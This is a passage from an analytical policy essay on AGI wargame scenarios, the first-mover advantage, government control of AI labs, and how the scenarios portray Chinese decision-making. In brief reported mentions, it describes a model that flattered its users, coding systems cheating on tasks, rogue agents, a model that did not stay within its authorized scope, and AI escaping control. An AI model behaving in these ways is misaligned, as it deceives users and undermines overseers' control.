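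Kreps thinks the main danger is the "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives. When governments cannot tell what a rival has or intends, they assume the worst and may act before the rival gets stronger. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period of ambiguity would leave less time for such mistakes.

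Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and even partly similar forecasts would give diplomats a starting point. This requires governments to know enough about one another's progress. Kreps does not expect them to share their code, but she thinks that published evaluations and the scale of computing and energy use could show roughly how far each has progressed.

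Whether a shorter period is safer depends on how much faster progress raises the annual risk. If 20 years of slow progress carried a 2 percent chance of a major crisis each year, the total chance would be about 33 percent. Over five years of fast progress, the total would be lower, about 23 percent, if the annual chance were 5 percent, but higher, about 41 percent, if it were 10 percent. The two paths would be equally dangerous at just under 8 percent a year for the fast one.

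Kreps's historical example also weakens her argument. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so both sides already had the technology before the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. Having the bomb did not end the ambiguity about how the other side would use it.

Miles Brundage makes the strongest case against speed, arguing that AI is hard to make safe because developers do not fully understand how their systems work, and that competition gives them a reason to release those systems anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy saying it might relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. In earlier years, companies sometimes held models for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks.

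Brundage argues that if the companies had simply become better at testing, as a defender could claim, they should have been fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems cheated on their tasks.

He fears four kinds of crisis:

- a "flash war" between automated systems that escalates before people can intervene
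- a preemptive attack on a rival's AI program
- a biological attack or cyberattack that AI makes possible
- a loss of control

Speed could add to the dangers of a race. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop hotlines and ideas such as mutually assured destruction, but an AI breakthrough could change the situation within weeks. Kreps and Brundage both worry about governments attacking out of fear, but they disagree about whether more time would calm them.

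Brundage thought AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was premature, but his argument depends only on rapid progress. Although the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 made his concerns about control more concrete, it does not prove that competition was to blame, since a careful company with no rivals could also misjudge what its agents would do.

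Brundage has the better argument about safety, but Kreps is right that ambiguity is itself dangerous. Her case is weakest where it links speed to transparency. A government that expects to gain a lot by being first has a strong reason to hide its progress, and she concedes that a country could be at a disadvantage if it opened up and its rival did not. Governments could become more transparent without moving faster, and Brundage also wants more transparency. He proposes tracking advanced chips and reducing "dark compute", computing power whose use outsiders can't account for.

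That would help with the detection a grim trigger depends on, but it would not be easy. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set standards that make military systems recognizable.

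### Whether a lead would last

Even a large lead might give less leverage over a nuclear power than the word "dominance" suggests. James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, won by whoever will accept more risk.

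To escape this, a country with AGI would need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or block every one the rival tried to deliver. Fearon thinks neither is likely. Thousands of parts would have to work together in an attack that nobody could test beforehand, and the rival could add decoys, keep bombers in the air or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities.

His argument covers only some of what the first mover could gain. It offers little reassurance to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, and it does not rule out a lasting economic lead. It would also calm the race only if leaders believed it. Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter that what officials believe about AGI can matter more than what it can do.

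The main argument for a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once one group has automated this research, because each improved system would help build the next.

However, faster progress can widen the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. If China automates its research six months after the United States and then improves at the same pace, it remains six months behind. At the 4.7-month doubling time estimated for cyber tasks, a six-month lead means that the leader's systems can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower's can. If task length doubled every month, the leader's systems could handle tasks 64 times as long.

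To make its lead last, the United States would have to use that time to slow China down or build something China could not copy. IAPS expects that a leader that is far enough ahead will interfere with its rivals' AI development. The argument for a lasting lead therefore depends partly on the leader deciding to attack or obstruct a rival, which the rival would have reason to expect.

Computing power is a more solid advantage, because chip factories and data centers are expensive and slow to build. According to figures CNAS cited, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power. If China had all the rest and stole an American model, it could still run only about a third as many copies. But Brundage notes that a company can use a data center in another country, and that China may eventually make more of its own advanced chips.

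A rival can catch up fastest by stealing the leader's model. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. Because a thief can copy a finished model without paying to develop it, a lead in research is much less secure than a lead in factories.

Kreps welcomes the Trump administration's support for open models because outsiders can inspect them and so judge American progress better. But a Chinese company can also build on them without having to steal anything. A policy that reduces ambiguity about American progress therefore also reduces the advantage of being first, which might weaken the incentive to race.

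Slow adoption gives followers still more time. RAND cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which more than three-quarters were not making even moderate use of AI agents. Many of those companies were in countries where the best models were on sale. Mueller expects armed forces and major economies to need more than a few years to integrate AGI.

The estimate that China is three to five months behind in cyber capabilities is weakly sourced. Even if it is roughly right, it fits both the first-mover and the fast-follower arguments, because a short gap could become decisive if AI research speeds up enough. A better test would be whether the gap in months widens as AI does more of the research. If the gap stays the same while armies and companies take years to adopt each advance, the case for fast following will be stronger.

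Current evidence supports a temporary first-mover advantage better than a permanent one, but the possibility of a permanent one is serious enough to plan for. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that does not depend on winning the race or slowing it.

China might even prefer to come second. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, expecting China to be better at putting AGI to use. They would then want spies inside American laboratories but, contrary to Root's opening game, would have little reason to sabotage them. In that case, the United States would gain more from protecting its models than from developing them faster, since China could copy each new model.

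## Government control of AI companies in the scenarios

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, AI companies may be unable to keep determined foreign governments from stealing their models. A government that helps will probably want some say in what the company does, and the scenarios differ widely on how much say it gets.

### Five degrees of control

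| Degree of control | What the government does | Trigger | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership | Asks companies for information and expertise | An attack that officials cannot analyze alone | Robot Insurgency |
| Security requirements | Makes companies protect their models | Fear of theft | The New '90s |
| Support in return for oversight | Offers data, energy or money on conditions | A company claims AGI and asks for help | Two Moonshots, without the conditions |
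| Compulsion under emergency law | Orders companies to act | A company refuses, or suppliers put other customers first | None of the four scenarios |
| Direct control | Decides what companies build and who may use it | AI that helps attackers more than defenders | The New '90s |

In Robot Insurgency, the players needed companies' help to shut down machines and study the rogue agents, but Smith and colleagues report that the players were unsure how to coordinate with them. The report contains no plan for dealing with a company that refused to help. A taxi firm that believed its driverless cars were safe might well object to losing all its income, and the government would then need legal authority to shut the firm down.

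The company in Two Moonshots asks for government support, which gives the government a good chance to set conditions. Players offered the laboratories data and looser energy rules, and Predd and colleagues stress the need for a framework for dealing with AI companies. But their summary mentions no oversight that the company would have to accept in exchange. The government can obtain conditions more easily before it hands over classified records than afterward.

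"The New '90s" includes both government security requirements for AI companies and direct government control of them. Pavel and colleagues explain why the government would take control but not which law would allow it.

The government has less control over AI companies in "The AGI Coup" than in any row of the table. The armed forces quickly adopt AGI for critical tasks, which makes the government an important customer, but it does not direct the developers. Comparing this scenario with "The New '90s" does not show that state control prevents disaster, because Pavel and colleagues also assume that alignment succeeds in "The New '90s" and fails in "The AGI Coup". Officials in a hurry could also neglect safety, just as companies do.

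Forecasters think taking over a company is one of the less likely ways for the government to run an AI project. In IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, participants considered how Washington might lead a project to build and acquire AIR-10, the study's milestone for advanced AI. They gave a government-led consortium a 14 percent chance, a single private contractor 9 percent, a government laboratory 4 percent, a nationalized company 4 percent and legal compulsion of a company 3 percent. Nationalization and compulsion make up about a fifth of the 34 percent total. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent.

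### The Manhattan Project proposal

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government-backed "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

The Commission proposed that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give items needed for AI development a "DX" rating, the highest in the defense priority system. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others.

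Suppose a factory can make 100 large electrical transformers a year and has promised 60 to ordinary power companies. If AI data centers then place DX-rated orders for 70, which the factory must fill first, the power companies get only 30. The rating would speed up the AGI program by delaying other customers, some of which might run hospitals or water systems.

On the scale of control, the contracts are support, and the rating is compulsion, largely of suppliers. The Commission did not propose that the government take over an AI laboratory, although the comparison with the Manhattan Project, a secret military program, suggests something close to that. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes the plan as close to command-and-control powers over any resource the race required, and says the Commission barely explained it. That criticism is fair, because the recommendation does not settle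 who would own the AGI or who would decide when it was safe to use.

The idea of government control was already circulating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close, much as physicists once had about the atomic bomb. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) recommended "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project and other past efforts. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) noted a broad bipartisan desire to beat China at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much AI regulation.

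### RAND's replies

Matt Chessen, who co-wrote *Two Moonshots*, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, replied to the Commission in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They accept that the United States should lead in AGI and that a large national program could help. They want to model it on the Apollo moon program.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost roughly 0.4 percent of national output a year, which Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with one purpose, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be valuable in many fields, so they would spend the money on education, help for small businesses, energy, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. Their program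 would include some security requirements, such as protecting the most expensive models from theft, but would leave development largely to companies.

Like Egan and colleagues, they treat nuclear power as a warning about public trust. They count only 11 deaths from it in the United States in 70 years, but say it is unpopular partly because people associate it with weapons. They fear that a secret, militarized AGI program would make AI unpopular too.

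Their argument is weaker on China. They hope presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific project will reduce the risk of conflict, but Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union, and their program would also serve defense. Chinese leaders might reasonably judge the program by its military uses rather than its name. Openness could still help by giving them less reason to suspect a secret breakthrough.

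Other RAND researchers reject the idea of a sprint. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* proposes a "diffusion marathon", in which the United States concentrates on spreading AI through its economy. Frelinger and Mueller would prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, partly by making the AI industry more resilient. Neither approach depends on the government owning the first AGI, so RAND's researchers don't all treat the takeover in "The New '90s" as a goal.

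### Arguments for and against central control

The risk of theft is the strongest reason for centralization. Suppose four companies have equally valuable models and each has a 20 percent chance of losing its model to spies in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that spies steal at least one model that year is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. For a single project with the same security, it would be 20 percent.

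But the government could get a similar benefit without merging the companies. If security requirements reduced each company's risk of theft to 5 percent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 19 percent. A single project would also attract more spies, since everything worth stealing would be in one place.

Central control could also limit misuse, because each additional developer might release a dangerous model. This is the reasoning behind "The New '90s". The reasoning is persuasive if one careless release could do great harm, but officials might reduce the danger enough without central control by testing models before release.

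A single project could develop AI faster by pooling chips, electricity and engineers, but it could also spend years on the wrong technique while a rival tried several. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* gives a related warning about government policies that reduce the number of suppliers. Among its examples is the "Last Supper" of 1993, a dinner at which the Pentagon encouraged defense companies to merge. A government that depended on one AI developer would have less choice if that developer performed badly.

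The main objection to government control is that it concentrates power. *Should there be just one western AGI project* concludes that centralization is "probably net bad" for this reason, though with great uncertainty. Several competing companies can check one another, and their customers can leave. A single project under the president would bring together the best AI, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. "The New '90s" avoids the problem by assuming that AGI does not undermine the state's legitimacy.

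A secret program could also lose talent. Security clearances are normally limited to American citizens, while AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers. Some would have to leave, and others might not want to do military work. The original Manhattan Project relied heavily on émigrés such as the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, so a secret program can include foreigners. But the government would have to make exceptions to the citizenship rule quickly.

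Pavel and colleagues warned in 2023 that a state program might start an arms race. Chessen and Martell add that the United States might lose a race with China, because large building projects are one of China's strengths. They note that China adds five times as much annual electricity generation as the United States does.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, objects that a race would leave no opportunity to solve the technical problem of controlling AGI, so the project could end with a system that nobody controls. Putting the laboratory under government command would not solve that problem, although a government without competitors at home might find it easier to slow down.

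The arguments about theft and misuse justify security requirements and testing more clearly than they justify a takeover. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* proposes a middle course, modeled on the partnership that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Companies would keep developing the technology while the government provided money and protection.

### Who is missing from the scenarios

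The scenarios include little about how anyone could resist government control. Players in RAND's standard exercises advise the president, so no one plays a judge or a member of Congress. Girven reports that industry leaders have taken part, but in Robot Insurgency every player took the role of a senior official, so nobody represented a company's board. Smith and colleagues list the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce, and the intelligence agencies, as sources of players, but not the Department of Justice, whose lawyers would have to defend an emergency order in court.

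The partial exceptions are two Robot Insurgency groups, which discussed civil rights, and RAND's games about the economy, which led to a proposal for spending powers that lawmakers would approve in advance. "Authoritarian Advantage" treats privacy laws and civil liberties mainly as obstacles that might slow democracies down. None of the four scenarios on the scale examines whether the same laws would stop an American president from taking over a company.

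A president who seized an AI company without clear approval from Congress would face a legal challenge. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Even a lawful seizure would generally entitle shareholders to compensation.

The emergency law most likely to be used is the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically. Among other powers, it lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow quotes former senator Phil Gramm, who called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", and a retired congressman with long defense experience, who thought that virtually nobody, including himself, really understood it. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used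 the act to regulate commercial AI, which CSIS calls unprecedented, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is unclear whether the act would let a president force a company to build or release a model, and an exercise could usefully make players try to answer that question.

Foreign employees could affect government control of an AI company as much as the law does. If the company's best engineers lost access to their work or resigned in protest, the government might control the buildings and computers but lose the people who knew how to improve the model. A two-hour exercise would end before this loss became a problem.

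### What happened in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which had been awarded a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials argued that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use their tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk.

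Anthropic held to its terms, and on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, and on March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

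The dispute supports the assumption that Washington will want more control as AI becomes useful to the armed forces, but it weakens the assumption, important in both "The New '90s" and Robot Insurgency, that companies will cooperate closely. It began without an attack or a Chinese breakthrough, the kinds of crisis that set off RAND's exercises. Unusually, the company wanted tighter limits than the government did.

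The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies were willing to replace it. If only one company had AGI, officials would have to accept its terms, do without AGI, or try to force it to cooperate. It is therefore even more important for a scenario with a single developer to explain what happens if a developer refuses the government's demands than for a scenario with several.

Companies also restricted their own models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

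These decisions make the trigger in "The New '90s" less plausible. AI had become much better at breaking into networks, but the government left the companies to decide who could use it. The decisions also count against the assumption in "The AGI Coup" that competition makes companies deploy whatever they have. This evidence is limited because OpenAI still released a version of Astra to the public, and a company can lift its restrictions when a competitor catches up.

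On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

The accord is at the voluntary end of the scale. It supports the assumption that Washington will try partnership first, and weakens the assumption that dangerous capabilities will quickly lead to direct control. If an auditor reported a serious fault in a model that the company still wanted to release, the government could only try to persuade the company not to release it, unless it had the legal authority to take one of the stronger steps.

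## How the scenarios portray Chinese decisions

Players in RAND's games can decide what an American president should do about AGI, but the scenario writers have usually decided what China does before the game starts. Much of the advice to the US government therefore depends on whether the writers understood the Chinese government.

### Mirror-imaging and its opposite

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which collects articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, warns against mirror-imaging, in which analysts who don't know how a foreign government thinks assume that it reasons as their own would. The encyclopedia article *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis* describes a variation in which analysts confuse the people they are studying with the image they have formed of them.

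India's nuclear tests of May 1998, for example, surprised American intelligence agencies, even though the party that had just taken power had said during its campaign that it would exercise India's option to have nuclear weapons. A review led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, partly blamed American officials' assumption that Indian leaders would weigh the costs much as Washington did.

The opposite error, which could be called exoticizing, is to treat foreign leaders as so alien that ordinary motives, such as fear of an accident, don't apply to them. An analyst can make both errors about the same government, for example by giving China an American goal and then assuming it will pursue that goal more recklessly than any American would.

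### Three versions of Beijing

| | What China wants | What it knows | What it believes about AGI | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two Moonshots** | AGI within 12 months | Left open | It is close and worth $200 billion | None, since the premise is invented |
| **Mushroom Cloud Computing** | Survival of its government | The American lead is growing | It may settle the balance of power for good | Comparison with Japan before Pearl Harbor |
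| **Catalyzing Crisis** | Fast AI development and control of information | Too little, because officials hide accidents | Nothing specific, since the claim concerns AI in general | Past crises and censorship |

The program in *Two Moonshots* is closer in scale to American AI spending than to Chinese AI spending. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, mentions a state-backed AI fund of $8.2 billion for start-ups and tens of billions of dollars in private investment. In *Two Moonshots*, Beijing commits about 24 times the value of that fund to a single 12-month project. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that four American companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

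A large state program would fit China's past policy, however. The Special Competitive Studies Project cites estimates that China's government has pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s. But the program's goal and pace look borrowed from America. RAND's own study contrasts Washington's talk of a race to AGI with a less abstract discussion in Beijing, centered on economic and industrial uses. That study appeared less than four months before Predd and colleagues published the results of Two Moonshots.

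In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the risk of war depends on Chinese leaders believing that AGI will bring lasting dominance. The paper treats this belief only as a condition and supports it mainly with an analogy to Pearl Harbor. The same belief is easier to document in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good.

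*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a similar leap at a CNAS event. Harry Krejsa, of Carnegie Mellon University, asked why AI had not already done more to destabilize relations. He said that if he were Xi Jinping, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". This is close to textbook mirror-imaging, but Krejsa also noticed that Chinese behavior did not fit the assumption. One explanation is that Xi does not share American laboratories' expectations for AI.

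So far, Beijing has responded to American chip controls mainly by trying to replace the chips. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to commit further to a fully self-reliant supply chain. This is some evidence against the Taiwan scenario, though policymakers might act differently if they came to see AGI as decisive.

*Catalyzing Crisis*, by Drexel and Withers, comes closer to exoticizing, because it presents haste and concealment as especially Chinese dangers. Official texts from Beijing complicate that portrayal. In the 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the internet regulator warned that AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete "with humanity for control", as quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In July 2026 Xi said that AI should always remain under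 human control.

Such statements do not prove that Chinese companies are careful. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant because their models trailed American ones by months or more. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, added that they lacked the American culture of evaluating effects on society. Drexel and Withers may be right to worry about Chinese safety practice, but leaders' ignorance is a poor explanation for any weaknesses in it.

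### Stokes's four lenses and an earlier memo

In *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes examines whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, rather than assuming that it is racing. He uses four interpretations of what is happening in the country and finds none sufficient alone. He concludes that China's approach is, in CNAS's summary, a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not its guiding aim, and it might never be.

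The evidence Stokes cites is mixed. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports that he finds no formally defined national goal of reaching AGI, which fits a government mainly interested in using AI. But China's current five-year plan mentions exploring paths toward AGI, as a government keeping its options open might do. Some Chinese companies and institutions name AGI as a long-term aim, much as American ones do. China is also investing heavily in "embodied AI", meaning AI built into robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Some researchers think this could lead to general intelligence by a different route from the one American companies favor.

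Nineteen months before Stokes's report, the Special Competitive Studies Project had stated much more confidently, in its memo to the incoming president, that the United States and China were "openly competing for global leadership in AGI". It compared the two countries' technology, national ambition and infrastructure, and judged that the best American models performed better but that China was better organized to pursue AGI.

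The memo offers three pieces of evidence for China's ambition. Two are research institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the memo describes as national programs openly aiming at AGI. They are evidence of ambition, but they don't amount to a national mobilization. The third is Xi's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which the memo supports with a plan from 2017. That goal concerns AI in general rather than AGI specifically.

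The memo also treats AGI as the successor to electrification and digitization, a technology that will drive whole economies. By that standard, almost any Chinese program to put AI into factories could count as an attempt to develop AGI.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian identifies three mistakes common in American accounts of Chinese AI: taking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and examples for the whole landscape. She is not writing about the memo, but it is open to the last two criticisms. It cites China's electricity output, which was twice America's in 2022, and its three million 5G base stations as evidence of a capacity for AI. Electricity is useful for training models, but it does not produce AGI without enough advanced chips.

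### What Chinese plans and companies show

Part of the disagreement among specialists is over how to translate the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean general-purpose AI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings scholar of Chinese technology policy, finds in an essay on High Capacity that officials use it almost interchangeably with "AI". He cites a set of measures by the city of Beijing that has the term in its title. The measures support computing, data, models and applications, and nothing in them suggests a radical change in society.

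The strongest case that China wants AGI is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025). It traces local AGI initiatives back to 2020 and argues that the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 made AGI-linked targets part of national modernization. If Chan's reading is right, some of those local initiatives were ordinary support for AI. The paper also describes two pillars of Beijing's strategy, frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy, which the Party sees as reinforcing each other.

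Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). According to Business Standard's *Beyond AI*, China's five-year plan for 2026–30 calls for both exploring paths toward AGI and using AI more widely in industry. It also lists quantum technology, nuclear fusion, 6G and brain-computer interfaces among the industries of the future. A government focused entirely on AGI would probably not back so many other technologies.

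Chinese executives are less ambiguous about AGI than officials are. Chan notes that many of them, including DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, talk openly and often about pursuing it. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was the company's primary objective. A scenario in which a Chinese company surprises Beijing as well as Washington would fit this evidence better than one that begins with an order from the Party.

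China may also take a different technical route to AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents high-ranking Chinese scientists who think it unwise to rely on large language models alone. *China's Embodied AI* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes state support for robots and drones both as products and as a path to AGI. In a related article, CSET argues that China pursues AGI and wide adoption of AI at the same time, through several kinds of research, including brain-inspired AI.

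ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes two ways Americans could misread China's approach to AGI. If Beijing decided to race, it might not rush to build the software system that American laboratories have in mind. Chinese laboratories might also already be doing work that Silicon Valley would recognize as leading to AGI, even if they don't call it that. An intelligence officer watching for a Chinese copy of OpenAI could therefore miss a real program. Translating every *tongyong* as "AGI" could also lead an officer to report a program that doesn't exist.

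Later evidence supports Stokes's view that interest in AI is growing. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint. But *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026), published just before Xi's visit to Washington that month, still described a leadership focused on adoption it could monitor and steer. That desire for control gives the Party a reason to be cautious about AGI, which it might not be able to steer.

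The public record fits a modest pursuit of AGI within a much larger drive to use AI. The decision in Two Moonshots would be a sharp change of policy, but Chinese leaders could change their minds, and a secret decision would not appear in published plans.

### Planning for the ambitious China

A planner can accept all this and still prepare for an ambitious China. Stokes thinks a surprise breakthrough is possible, partly because of Chinese advances in robotics, and even a small chance of a large loss can justify preparation.

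Some American preparations change the chance that China will sprint for AGI. Suppose that chance is 10 percent, and a Chinese sprint would cause the United States a loss of 100. An American sprint would reduce that loss to 60 but add a loss of 2 whether or not China sprints. The expected loss is 10 without the American program and 8 with it, so the program is worthwhile. But if Beijing notices the program and becomes 20 percent likely to sprint, the expected loss rises to 0.2 × 60 + 2, or 14. The program stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of a Chinese sprint by more than about 3 percentage points.

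Chinese planners can apply the same reasoning to the United States. Suppose each country's chance of sprinting is 5 percent plus eight-tenths of the chance it assigns to the other. If both judge each other correctly, the chances settle at 25 percent. If each adds 10 percentage points to its estimate of the other to be safe, the chance p must satisfy p = 0.05 + 0.8(p + 0.1), which gives 65 percent. Each government would then put the other's chance at 75 percent and be nearly right, although 40 of the 65 points would come from the added suspicion.

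These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If the eight-tenths were three-tenths, the same margin of caution would raise the chance only from about 7 to 11 percent. How strongly Beijing actually reacts to American plans is therefore one of the most useful things a China specialist could estimate.

Chinese planners could easily find evidence of American ambition. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted an AGI computing cluster on a military base, led by a general, and a framework for destroying, disrupting or delaying hostile AGI systems. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning a race. An article on China-US Focus also misreads American policy by presenting the first Trump administration's 2019 order on AI as part of a strategy for leadership in AGI, although the order's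 title mentions only artificial intelligence.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. This probably understates Chinese companies' ambitions, but it identifies an incentive to keep portraying China as ambitious whatever the evidence. Qian found a similar problem in Washington, where nobody she asked had a clear answer about how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down.

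Planners can also take Chinese AI seriously without deciding whether Beijing wants AGI. In *Red Lines*, one of the reports collected in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Daniel Remler proposes measuring the absolute risks of China's advanced systems instead of asking who is ahead. For example, a Chinese model that helps criminals attack hospitals would be dangerous even if its developers never intended to get ahead of their rivals.

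### Making Beijing a better character

The simplest remedy is to have China specialists play the Chinese leadership. RAND's exercises have no such team, and its player counts for Robot Insurgency don't show which players had expertise on China. RAND employs people who study Chinese AI policy, so it could at least give players a dissenting brief. In Two Moonshots, for example, a specialist might tell them that the intelligence report had translated a program for general-purpose AI as a program for AGI, which would change the crisis without changing the budget.

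Specialists can share assumptions too, so a second remedy is to write several rival portrayals of Beijing. Of these scenario sets, Stokes's lenses come closest to this, though he uses them to interpret China and not to run the same crisis several times. Heuer recommended a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every plausible explanation and look for evidence against each.

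The technique shows why a mention of AGI in a five-year plan is weak evidence of a Chinese sprint. Suppose analysts put the chance of a sprint at 10 percent. They think the plan would mention AGI 90 percent of the time if China were sprinting and 80 percent of the time if it were only keeping its options open. The mention should then raise their estimate to only 11 percent. Secret orders of chips for one enormous data center would be stronger evidence. If such orders were 60 percent likely in a sprint and 5 percent likely otherwise, finding them would raise the estimate from 10 percent to 57 percent.

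A third remedy is to use scenarios written in China, which none of the sets discussed here includes. These would need careful reading, because Chinese authors cannot write freely about their leaders' mistakes and some of what they publish is aimed at foreigners. They could still show aims that American writers neglect. In July 2025, for instance, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. A Chinese scenario might well focus more on who writes the rules for AI than on AGI itself.

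Washington can also ask Beijing directly. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After they met again in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. China said it valued the American use of the term, but its own statement, reported by The Express Tribune, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

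Too much can be read into a name, but American officials would be mistaken to assume that their Chinese counterparts had come to discuss the same technology. They could begin by asking what Chinese officials mean by *tongyong rengong zhineng* and what they think a country would gain by having it first. Even if the answers were evasive or false, scenario writers could check them against Chinese spending and behavior. Two Moonshots based its portrayal of the Party leadership on less than that.

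## How they differ from the AI-safety community's scenarios

Some widely read AGI scenarios come from outside the national-security institutes, from the AI-safety community, a loose group of researchers and writers whose main worry is that advanced AI will escape human control. Pavel and colleagues cite three such works at the start of their study as detailed accounts of how AGI might develop, then set out to cover a broader range of outcomes.

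### The three works

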